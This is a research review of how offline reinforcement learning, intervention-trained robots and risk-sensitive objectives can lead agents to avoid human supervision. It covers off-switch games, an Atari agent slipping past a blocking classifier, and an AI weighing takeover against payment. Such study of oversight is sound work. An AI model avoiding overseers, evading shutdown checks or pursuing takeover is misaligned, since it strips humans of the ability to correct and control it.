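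The theorem also assumes that the world responds to the trained agent as it did during data collection, and removing a human supervisor can break that assumption. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains only safe crossings because an operator took over whenever a car came too close. If the company removes the operator, the robot could follow the logged actions and still reach states that the log doesn't contain. The safety claim therefore applies only to the robot together with its operator, unless the log also includes examples of how to handle those cars without the operator.

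### Earlier findings and follow-ups

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier paper from another group, reports that replacing all rewards with zeros or a constant often gave results similar to or better than those with the true rewards. In the published version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), an algorithm called AWR scored 1,152 on the hopper's medium log with the true reward, 1,193 with a constant one and 964 with zeros.

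Shin and colleagues attribute this to a similarity between offline learning and imitation, and they show that AWR with zero rewards is imitation. This explains the results on expert data well, but not ATAC's large gains over imitation on the hopper's medium log. They also found clear failures. In one maze, the log shows an agent travelling to random destinations, so staying close to the logged behaviour gives little guidance about where to go. AWR's score there fell from 134.6 to about 30 with a constant reward, below the 44.8 of a random policy.

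No group appears to have repeated the full experiment by December 2026, but later researchers have treated its main finding as a practical problem. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how to learn rewards from people's preferences. Benchmarks on which wrong rewards work well are a poor test of this, so the team collected new data, including varied Meta-World logs. On a box-closing task, IQL succeeded in 93% of trials with the true reward and in 10% with a reward that a standard method had learned from 500 comparisons.

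*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same logs because agents can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. However, agents trained on Li and colleagues' Meta-World logs did succeed with such rewards. The bias therefore depends on how people collect and mark the data, not just on the task.

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) offers some support for pessimism when a reward is imperfect. In several of its experiments with less pessimistic methods, an agent's scores under the learned and true rewards moved in opposite directions during training. With a method that restricted the agent to actions supported by the logged data, the two scores moved together in the examples shown.

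### Interventions can make the bias helpful or harmful

Li and colleagues say that intervening during data collection typically creates length bias. They prove this for two kinds of intervention. In one, people stop a run whenever its reward falls far below the maximum. In the other, they block any action that would leave even the best policy much worse off. The logged data is then close to good behaviour, even if the policy that collected it was poor. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) call this an implicit human bias in the workshop version of the paper, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data*.

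In this account, the agent learns what to avoid from interventions, without anyone having to label it. If the delivery robot's operator stops only the crossings that are going wrong, the robot can learn from the completed crossings how to cross without being stopped. An agent that sticks to logged actions and crosses as the robot did in those runs would need fewer interventions because it behaves better.

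If the operator stops every crossing, the detour is the only route the log records to the end. The robot then avoids the junction, even if the operator was only being cautious. The survival instinct is the same in both cases, but they differ in whether the log contains a complete run through the supervised junction.

Li and colleagues focus on helpful biases, but they warn that a bias can also work against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. They give gender and racial bias as examples, and say that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily correct such biases. The same should hold for a bias towards avoiding an overseer. If the company gave the robot a modest bonus for entering the junction, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would still take the detour as long as no logged run got through. To change this, the company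 would need to collect some runs that did get through.

Wrong rewards could also help to diagnose such a problem. Li and colleagues propose estimating a log's positive bias by training agents on zero, random and negated rewards and computing

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}},$$

where $\hat J^*$ is the estimated best return and each $J$ is the true return of an agent trained on that reward. Using the scores in the table and taking 100 as the best, the hopper's medium log gets about 12 and the half-cheetah's medium-expert log about 1.7. A company could also count crossings in such a test. If the robot takes the detour under all three rewards, the log is probably responsible.

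### The benchmarks have no overseer to avoid

These experiments show that pessimistic agents can favour behaviour found in the logged data, even when it conflicts with their reward. They don't show that interventions leave supervised states poorly covered in the data, or that staying close to the data reduces useful oversight, because no benchmark includes an overseer the agent could avoid. In the hopper task, a fixed rule ends the episode when, for instance, the body is too low or too tilted. The agent can prevent this only by staying upright, which is also most of what the task requires.

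An agent can avoid being stopped and still do the task poorly. ATAC agents trained with negated rewards on the hopper's random log stayed up for 959 steps on average but scored only 30.5, because they didn't move forward well.

A modified lava grid could test avoidance of an overseer directly. Suppose a key worth 1 lies on a supervised route and a key worth 0.5 on an unsupervised one. The overseer stops some runs on the supervised route at the sixth step, purely out of caution, which puts the agent in a "halted" state from which no logged run continues. Leaving out step costs and count penalties, the researchers' formula values that state at −16. If the overseer stops a share $p$ of the runs, the supervised route scores

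$$(1-p)\times 1+p\times(-16)=1-17p.$$

The agent would switch to the unsupervised route once the overseer stopped more than about 3% of the runs. A learner that valued a stop at zero would switch only above 50%. The stops would have no effect on the agent's choice if the log recorded the same state for a halted agent as for one passing through the square, because the algorithm would then use the value of the runs that continued.

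## Do agents trained on interventions avoid the places where people intervene?

In many robot-learning experiments, unlike offline benchmarks, an overseer watches the robot train, and the learning method turns each intervention into a training signal. Some of these agents learn to avoid the places where interventions happen. The clearest case is the simulated lunar lander described earlier, which learned to stay away from the ground. It supports the third part of the hypothesis, that an agent can learn to avoid supervision, but not the second part, about pessimism, because the researchers explicitly rewarded the lander for avoiding stops.

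### Penalties, corrections and bonuses

The simplest signal is a penalty when the intervention begins. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, with no task reward. They argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car would learn little from copying the braking and would do better to avoid the situations that made it necessary. RLIF is therefore meant to make agents avoid some states where people intervene, which is desirable when those states are near-collisions.

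Luo and colleagues' method relies on the assumption that a person is more likely to step in when the agent's action is bad. In one of their simulations, an artificial expert usually intervenes when its own action looks better than the agent's by more than a set margin. RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, a family of methods that imitate an expert's corrections.

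*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller penalty and spreads it over several steps. Its robot arm starts with a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and learns adjustments to it. When a person takes over, the robot gets a penalty of 0.05 for the last step before the takeover, 0.03 for the one before it and 0.018 for the one before that. Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalized. The robot also gets a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 2 for failure, and it imitates the person's corrections.

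On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without imitation, it reached only 20%. The robot therefore learned more from the corrections than from the penalty.

*Q-OIL*, by contrast, adds a bonus to the steps during which a person is in control.

### When a penalty changes the route

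A penalty for interventions can make the delivery robot take a detour even if its value estimates aren't pessimistic. Suppose the operator takes over in half of all crossings, purely out of caution, and each time the company penalises the step into the junction. Crossing is worth 8.1 before penalties and the detour is worth 5.9, so the robot switches to the detour once the penalty exceeds 4.4.

Published penalties fall on both sides of this threshold. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 10 for each intervention. If the delivery robot had the same penalty, crossing would be worth 3.1 and it would take the detour. Res-HIL's penalties add up to about 0.1 per takeover, so crossing would still be worth about 8 and the robot would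 cross. Under RLIF, deliveries would earn nothing, so crossing would be worth −0.5 and the detour 0, and the robot would take the detour.

Wu and colleagues offer a proof that their penalty doesn't change which policy is best. They assume that people always intervene before an unacceptable state and judge each state consistently, though they acknowledge that consistency is hard in practice because attention varies and people disagree. The conclusion holds if nobody interrupts the best policy, since the penalty then lowers only the value of the alternatives. The cautious operator breaks this condition by interrupting the best route.

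*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) raises a related problem with models that predict when operators will take over. Their predictions reflect operators' habits and limited attention as well as real danger. If designers used these predictions as a reward, the robot could start avoiding even the open space on the way to an object. The paper's method, WHIRL, therefore uses the prediction when adjusting the policy but keeps it out of the reward and the value estimates, so the Bellman update doesn't pass it back to earlier states.

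### Many policies can avoid every intervention

Pronovost and colleagues explain mathematically why avoiding interventions may not be enough to learn a task. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the overseer intervenes there, the policy's intervention rate is

$$\mathcal I(d)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[\phi(s,a)\big].$$

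The distributions $d$ possible in a given task form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. Because the intervention rate is linear in $d$, the policies that minimise it occupy one face of the polytope, which Pronovost and colleagues call the minimal-intervention face. This face may range from a single corner to a very large side.

If the overseer stops every action that differs from the best policy's, an agent can avoid interventions only by following that policy. If the overseer stops only one bad action in one state, many policies avoid interventions, including useless ones. The researchers measure how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies that minimise interventions. When that difference is small, any such policy is nearly as good as the best of them.

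Suppose the delivery robot's operator stops only careless crossings. The robot can then keep its intervention rate at zero by crossing carefully (worth 8.1), taking the detour (5.9) or staying at the depot (0).

The face can also exclude actions that the overseer never stops. If the operator stops every robot inside the junction, driving towards the junction inevitably leads to an intervention, so only the detour and the depot remain in the face.

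RLIF's learning algorithm chooses among policies with equal intervention rates by adding a small reward for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as this reward becomes very small, RLIF treats all intervention-free policies as equally good and favours the more random ones.

### The lander that stayed away from the ground

An experiment tested this on the lunar lander, using recordings of an expert agent to identify combinations of speed and height that the expert never reached. A program then stopped the learning agent whenever it reached one of them.

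The agent that stayed away from the ground was trained with RLIF, and its behaviour varied from run to run. An agent trained with the researchers' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), also avoided being stopped but learned to land. The researchers could tell the two behaviours apart because they measured task success with the overseer removed, separately from the intervention rate.

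This avoidance happened because the reward didn't distinguish landing from hovering. The experiment applies most directly to emergency stops, because the overseer never took over to demonstrate a landing, although an expert can do so in the original RLIF.

An incomplete reward can also produce poor behaviour without making the agent avoid any particular place. In the half-cheetah task, the agent trained with RLIF bounced up and down while moving forward slowly, whereas the agent trained with RIFT ran faster.

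### RIFT uses an earlier policy to break ties

RIFT starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, such as one trained on demonstrations, and maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy differs from the prior, and $\omega$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. When $\omega$ is small, avoiding interventions comes first, and closeness to the prior determines the choice among policies that avoid them equally well. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective never has a higher intervention rate than the prior.

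Suppose the delivery robot's prior chooses a careless crossing 50% of the time, a careful crossing 30%, the detour 19% and the depot 1%. For a single choice, the solution is proportional to $\pi_0e^{-\phi/\omega}$. As $\omega$ approaches zero, the probability of the careless crossing falls to zero, and the probabilities of the others rise to 60% for the careful crossing, 38% for the detour and 2% for the depot. The robot then earns about 7.1 on average. With entropy alone, it would choose equally among these three options and earn about 4.7.

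The robot can also keep a bad habit from its prior. Suppose pessimistic offline training had produced a prior that gave the detour a probability of 89%, each kind of crossing 5% and the depot 1%. After RIFT removed the careless crossings, the robot would take the detour about 94% of the time. This is an inference from the formula, since the priors in the experiments came from imitating an expert rather than from pessimistic training.

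One of the researchers' own tests supports this concern. They gave RIFT a prior trained only to avoid interventions. The prior alone landed successfully nearly half the time, and adding RIFT barely changed that rate. They also prove that no single rule for choosing from the minimal-intervention face works for every reward, unless the face contains only one distribution.

### Looser, later and mistaken stops

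In another set of experiments, the overseer stopped any action whose value was more than $B$ below that of the best action. In the lander task, the researchers set $B$ to 1, 3 or 5. RLIF performed well under strict supervision but did worse as the overseer tolerated larger mistakes. RIFT did better than RLIF across the settings, especially when supervision was loose and the prior was good. It had the same advantage in the half-cheetah and two-legged walker tasks.

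They also delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps. The table shows the lander's success rate at some of these delays.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results varied widely between runs, so the differences among delays of 4 to 20 steps may be due to chance, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. A late stop makes it harder for the agent to learn which action caused it, and RLIF has no other information about the task.

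Missed stops had little effect on RIFT. When the overseer missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT still landed 95% of the time, compared with 20% for RLIF. Unnecessary stops lowered RIFT's success rate more, to 91% when false alarms were frequent enough to stop about 90% of good landings, and to 61% when they were frequent enough to stop 99%. At that point RIFT did no better than RLIF, which succeeded 59% of the time.

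Pronovost and colleagues attribute this decline to missing data, since each stop prevents the agent from seeing the rest of the episode. This supports part of the hypothesis's first link, that interventions can cut the record short, but it doesn't show that the agent assigned low values to the missing states or flew elsewhere because of them.

Both lander agents used the soft actor-critic algorithm, which usually applies a mild ensemble penalty by taking the lower of two value estimates. The researchers didn't vary this penalty, so their results can't show whether it contributed to avoidance.

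### Ending an episode can teach avoidance by itself

Another lander experiment comes closer to showing unintended avoidance. The researchers set the intervention penalty to zero, so the agent had no direct reason to change its prior policy, but they coded each stop as the end of the task. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed.

Coding the stop as final removed all later reward, including the reward for staying close to the prior. The researchers normally code stops as truncations to avoid this. The result supports the earlier calculations, in which coding stops as final caused avoidance even without pessimism. An experiment testing whether pessimism causes avoidance would therefore have to vary pessimism while coding stops the same way throughout.

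### People intervene when progress stalls

The overseers in the lander experiments were programs, and people may intervene differently. In the *Q-OIL* pilot study, eight people each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained separate reference agents to estimate the value of each state and action.

Just before an intervention, the robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, as at other times, but it had made little progress over the preceding steps. A model based on recent progress identified 61% of intervention steps in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the latest action. But only 17.5% of the steps that the progress model flagged were real interventions, so stalled progress only partly explains when people intervened.

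This weakens the assumption behind RLIF. If a person intervenes after the robot has been stuck for several seconds, the last action may be no worse than the ones before it. The penalty would still lower the value of that action, and the Bellman update would then lower the value of the earlier actions that led to it. If robots tend to get stuck at a necessary but difficult step, the penalty could make them less likely to approach it. *Q-OIL* did not test this effect.

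The corrections were also imperfect. The study estimated that human actions during interventions led to routes about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the recorded intervention segments left the robot further from its goal. Even so, every participant's actions were better than the robot's more than half the time.

### Why the bonus needs a separate value network

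If a method rewards the robot for receiving help, the robot may learn to get into trouble. Suppose the operator controls the delivery robot for five steps, each with a bonus of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonuses are worth about 2.05 when the takeover begins. An ordinary Bellman update would add about 1.8 to the value of the robot's last action before the takeover, even if that action was stalling in the road.

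*Q-OIL* prevents this with two value networks, or critics. The task critic, $Q_{\text{TD}}$, learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, learns towards

$$r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{bonus}}+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{TD}}(s',a')\big].$$

The future value in this formula comes from the task critic, so it contains no bonuses. In the example, the human's steps get their bonus, but that bonus doesn't raise the value of the stalling action.

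The researchers showed the problem in a 20-by-20 grid. With a single critic, the bonus spread to all visited states and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal. With separate critics, the values rose towards the goal and the agent reached it. In simulated robot tasks, the success rate with separate critics remained stable as the researchers increased the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, but the single-critic version failed at high bonuses.

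RLIF's penalty is meant to spread back to earlier states so that the agent learns to avoid trouble in advance, but this can also make the agent avoid a place that the task requires. In Q-OIL, the bonus doesn't change the task critic's values for states before a takeover, so the method gives the robot no direct reason to avoid or seek supervision. The paper acknowledges that neural networks can still generalise a bonus to similar situations.

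### A lower count can have several causes

Many robot experiments report fewer interventions, but few test whether the robot has started avoiding supervised states. The task itself sometimes helps rule this out. In Res-HIL's easy peg-insertion task, the share of time under human control approached zero as the robot reached 100% success from 50 fixed test positions. The robot can't insert a peg without going to the hole, so this is good evidence that its behaviour improved.

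*Q-OIL* provides similar evidence from a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket. After 17 takeovers during training, the robot completed the task in 50% of trials. With a comparison method, it learned to pick up the bottle but never completed the task, even after 36 takeovers. Putting the bottle in the pocket required the most help, and counting only pickups would have missed that step.

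The number of human interventions can also fall because something else replaces the human. In *UniIntervene++*, people intervened during 0.77% of training, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, and average success rose from 84% to 90%. But the system had two automated forms of help, one that guided the arm back towards a recorded demonstration and one that carried out programmed movements. It periodically turned both off to test the robot alone, and those tests made the robot's progress easier to judge than the number of human interventions did.

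Success and intervention rates don't always improve together. In the same experiments, a system called AutoSERL needed human help for 14% of training but succeeded in only 74% of trials. HIL-SERL needed nearly four times as much help and succeeded more often. These figures can't show whether AutoSERL's robot avoided difficult states or performed worse in them.

### When an agent stops needing the overseer

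The early Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues show how avoidance can make oversight harder to improve. The team used a human's blocking decisions to train a program, called the Blocker, to take over from the human. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The agent learned to avoid that area most of the time and still mastered the game.

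But a well-behaved agent gave the overseer fewer examples to learn from. At first, about one in 166 observations involved an attempted catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours at 0.8 seconds per observation. Later in training, attempts became as rare as one in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues estimate that if the agent had behaved this way from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. This supports the fourth part of the hypothesis in one respect, because avoiding interventions can deprive an overseer of useful information even when the agent is behaving well.

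The avoidance also wasn't completely reliable. The trained Pong agent still attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes, so the Blocker had to remain in place. The attempts stopped when the researchers turned off both learning and randomness in the agent's choices, which suggests that continued training was making it forget what it had learned.

In Road Runner, the agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The Blocker was meant to prevent those deaths, but after 16 million frames the agent found a way past an early version of it. The agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger in that unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Correcting mistakes in the training labels and retraining the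 Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

This is closer to hiding from an overseer than the lander's behaviour was, although the agent found the weakness through random exploration and did not need to represent the Blocker as something to deceive. It also went towards an unusual state because of the extra points, whereas a pessimistic agent would have expected less reward there.

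## Do risk-sensitive objectives push towards or away from supervision?

The pessimistic methods described so far lower an option's value when the log holds little data about it. A risk-sensitive objective gives bad outcomes more weight than a simple average would, so it lowers the value of an option that sometimes turns out badly, even if the log covers that option well. Whether this pushes an agent towards or away from supervision depends mostly on whether its worst outcomes are accidents or being stopped by a supervisor.

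### Thin data and bad luck

Suppose a supervised route gives a reward of 10, but the operator stops 20% of trips, and a stopped trip gives 0. The average reward is 8, with a standard deviation of 4 across trips. The typical error in the estimated average is 0.8 after 25 logged trips and 0.04 after 10,000. More data therefore reduces the uncertainty that count-based and ensemble penalties are meant to measure, but the next trip still has a 20% chance of being stopped.

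Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this second kind of risk. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the expected return in the worst fraction α of outcomes. If $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the value that the return $Z$ falls below with probability $u$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

An ordinary value network can't supply this number, because it learns only the average return. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the whole distribution, often as a list of quantiles. In a method called QR-DQN, the network gives $N$ quantile estimates for each action, each standing for $1/N$ of the probability. The loss for the quantile at level τ is

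$$\rho_\tau(u)=u\,\big(\tau-\mathbb 1[u<0]\big),$$

where $u$ is the target return minus the estimate. At τ = 0.1, an estimate that is one point too high costs 0.9 and one that is one point too low costs 0.1. The estimate therefore settles near the bottom of the distribution, with about a tenth of outcomes below it.

With 20 quantiles, a well-trained network would assign the supervised route four values of 0 and sixteen of 10. The average of all twenty is 8, and the average of the lowest five is 2, which is the CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes.

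*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed list with a network that learns the full curve from probabilities to returns. Designers can make a policy more or less cautious by changing which part of the curve it uses. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same technique to costs, sampling from the upper end of the curve because high costs are the bad outcomes.

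### When the bad outcome is a stop

Suppose an unsupervised route pays a sure 6. The averages favour supervision, 8 to 6. The worst 25% of supervised trips consist of the 20% that the operator stops and another 5% that succeed, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.25}=\frac{0.20\times0+0.05\times10}{0.25}=2.$$

An agent that maximises CVaR at this level takes the unsupervised route, which has a CVaR of 6, over the supervised route, which has a CVaR of 2. It does so even though the designers haven't penalised interventions. The log may already cover both routes perfectly, so collecting more data wouldn't make it choose the supervised route.

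Other changes would bring the agent back to the supervised route. For any α of at least 0.2, that route scores $10-2/\alpha$, so the agent takes it once the objective covers more than the worst half of outcomes. At the original 25%, the agent takes it if the operator stops fewer than 10% of trips, or if a stopped trip is worth more than 5, perhaps because the operator drives the robot to the customer, though late.

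### When the bad outcome is an accident

Now suppose the unsupervised route gives a reward of 10 on most trips but −50 on the 10% that end in an accident. On the supervised route, the operator stops those trips in time, so their reward is 0. CVaR over the worst 10% is therefore 0 with supervision and −50 without it, which favours supervision.

The average here is already higher with supervision, 9 compared with 4, so the risk-sensitive objective changes the agent's choice only if the operator is overcautious. If the operator also stopped harmless trips making up 60% of all trips, the supervised average would drop to 3, and an agent maximising the average would leave. The CVaR agent is easy to supervise because it would stay even if the operator stopped every trip, since 0 is still better than −50, but it may not deliver much.

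The agent's data also has to include accidents. If the log contains only 20 unsupervised trips, there is a 12% chance that none of them ended in an accident. Every learned quantile for the unsupervised route would then be 10, compared with 0 for the supervised route, so the agent would leave supervision. With a 1% accident rate and 100 logged trips, the chance of seeing no accidents is 37%. A count penalty could help in this case because the unsupervised route is the one with little data.

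### The off-switch game

In these examples, a stop is just an event that reduces the agent's reward. *The Off-Switch Game* treats it as the human's judgment of a proposed action. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$ but can't write it down, and the robot, whose goal is to do what is best for the human, has only a probability distribution over $U$. The robot can act without asking, for a payoff of $U$, or switch itself off, for 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting, in which case the payoff is $U$ if the human approves and 0 if the human switches the robot off.

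If $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the human approves, the robot's incentive to defer is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi_H(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],0\}.$$

When the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. For example, if $U$ is −5 or 10 with equal probability, acting is worth 2.5 on average and deferring is worth 5.

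A robot that compares only worst cases also prefers deferring (worst case 0) to acting (worst case −5), because the human would veto the harmful action. But switching itself off also has a worst case of 0, so this rule gives the robot no reason to defer rather than switch itself off.

Suppose instead that the robot knows the action is worth 4, but there is a 5% chance that the human will wrongly veto it. A robot that maximises its worst-case outcome acts, because acting gives 4 and deferring could give 0. A robot that maximises its average outcome also acts, because deferring gives 3.8 on average. The paper proves that a robot certain of the action's value should defer only to a rational human.

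| Value of the action | Human's judgement | Worst case if acting | Worst case if deferring | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 or 10 | Always correct | −5 | 0 | Defer or switch off |
| −5 or 10 | May veto a good action | −5 | 0 | Defer or switch off |
| −5 or 10 | May also approve a bad one | −5 | −5 | Switch off |
| 4 | Always correct | 4 | 4 | Act or defer |
| 4 | May veto it | 4 | 0 | Act |

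A cautious agent that is uncertain about the outcome of an action is more likely to turn to its overseer, or at least less likely to act alone, but uncertainty about the overseer can have the opposite effect.

### Overseers who make mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* weighs the two against each other for a robot that maximises the average. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²,

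$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi_H'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi_H'$ is how quickly the human's approval rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when it is unsure and the human is perceptive. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car can identify the right action and the toddler can't.

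Later work relaxes the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot keeps its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

Even a small rate of human error can be enough to stop a confident robot from deferring. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. It believes the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who never errs is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

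CVaR makes this assistant more willing to defer. If it considers only the worst half of outcomes, the break-even error rate rises to about 1.8%. If it considers only the worst 10%, it prefers asking to booking outright at any error rate below 100%, although doing nothing then scores higher still. More generally, the definitions imply that whenever an average maximiser prefers deferring to acting in this game, a CVaR maximiser does too. Wrong vetoes make the agent miss some good outcomes, and CVaR gives the best of those little or no weight.

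The result was different for the two routes because the agent in that case could switch to another job with a sure payoff, whereas the off-switch game compares the same action with and without a human check.

It also matters that the human's answer takes effect automatically. Neth points out that if the agent instead hears the answer and then decides for itself, an agent that gives special weight to worst cases may prefer not to hear it, because the evidence could be misleading. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 90% and −5 otherwise, switching off is worth 0, and the human's answer is wrong 10% of the time. After a "no", the action is equally likely to be good or bad, so an agent that judges each option by the average of its worst half of outcomes would switch itself off. Before asking, it scores asking at 6.1 and acting without asking at 7, so it doesn't ask. An agent that maximises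 the average over all outcomes loses nothing by asking, but only because it would act even after a "no", so the human controls neither agent.

Neth adds that agents can also avoid information because they are averse to ambiguity, that is, to situations where they can't assign precise probabilities. This may apply to pessimistic methods that plan for the worst model consistent with the log, though Neth doesn't discuss these methods.

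### When the human knows less

Even a perfectly rational overseer may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version is installed. Running old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while running new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

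If the assistant always asks, the best average payoff is 1. Under the best joint policy, the assistant runs old code without asking and asks about new code, which raises the average to 1.75.

A risk-sensitive objective would change this policy, which scores −0.5 over the worst half of outcomes. If the assistant instead discards old code and asks about new code, the score rises to 0. The assistant then no longer bypasses the user, but its average payoff falls by half a point, to 1.25.

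Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make an optimal assistant defer less.

### Most robots are not playing this game

A delivery robot rewarded for deliveries isn't trying to learn what its operator values. *The Off-Switch Game* models a similar case, in which the human's decision is independent of $U$. If that human approves with probability $p$, deferring is worth $pU$, which is never more than the better of acting, worth $U$, and switching off, worth 0. An ordinary reward maximiser treats a veto as a chance loss of reward, not as evidence that the action was wrong.

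Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to optimise the human's utility, and that getting an agent to do this is an open problem. Hudson adds that in a gridworld like the off-switch one described earlier, penalising an agent for refusing shutdown requests gives it a reason to detour to the button that disables those requests.

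A risk-averse agent with the wrong goal can still prefer supervision if it offers a dependable reward. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value additional resources less and less, for example with the utility function $u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$ for wealth of $w$ dollars. Such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained language models to have this kind of preference in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). An AI with such a utility function still maximises expected utility, so Neth's argument about worst-case weighting doesn't apply to it.

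The preference reverses if the AI considers a takeover more certain than payment. A commenter in *risk averse ais*, an online discussion of the proposal, objects that a strong enough AI would reduce its risk most by taking over, so that humans couldn't interfere later. According to one reply, the example AI, with a salary worth $800 in total, would attempt a takeover only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might exceed that threshold. The proposal concerns interference more than state avoidance, but whether risk aversion pushes towards or away from supervision again depends on which option has the worse lower tail.

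### GAINS chooses actions by their worst outcomes

Few experiments combine a risk-sensitive objective with human interventions. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains robot arms this way because people are inconsistent about when they step in. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and for one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The same action can therefore lead to an intervention on one occasion and not on another, so the returns vary even if the robot and the task don't change.

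GAINS gives the robot a reward of 10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or for the step just before an intervention. Two networks learn 25 quantiles each. To choose an action, the robot draws several candidates from its policy, averages each candidate's quantiles below a threshold, and carries out the one with the highest average. Zhang and colleagues write that the purpose is "to avoid states likely to trigger human intervention", so any avoidance here is intended.

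The method is milder than the CVaR examples above because its threshold is 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the task, so the robot ignores only the best 50% or 30% of outcomes. At 0.7, the supervised route in the first example would score about 7.1 and beat the guaranteed 6. An intervention also lowers the robot's score only slightly if the correction leads to success, since the robot still ends up with about 9. The policy learns from average values, so the lower tail affects only which candidate the robot tries.

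On the simulated task Arrange-Boxes, GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials. When Zhang and colleagues removed the lower-tail selection, which takes the worst outcomes into account, the success rate fell by 13.4% and training produced 28 more safety violations on average. The violations were events such as leaving the workspace, moving too fast or colliding with itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether the robot avoided places where people intervened.

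The box task limited how much the robot could avoid. Early in training, pushing the boxes towards their goals often led to interventions or violations, and the robot chose conservative actions. Later, even the low quantiles rose above 6. The robot couldn't have reached 94% without pushing the boxes to their goals, so it had probably learned to push them well.

### What the GAINS measures could miss

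Zhang and colleagues report the success rate, safety violation rate, episode length and share of steps under human control. Together, these measures would reveal a robot that kept away from the task, because it would run out of time and fail. They did reveal overcaution in another test, where the researchers made large success rewards spread more slowly through the value estimates. Violations fell, but so did the success rate, by 30.7%. RLIF, which was trained on interventions alone, also got worse after about 3,000 steps on a cabinet-opening task. The researchers attribute this to RLIF learning mainly to avoid interventions.

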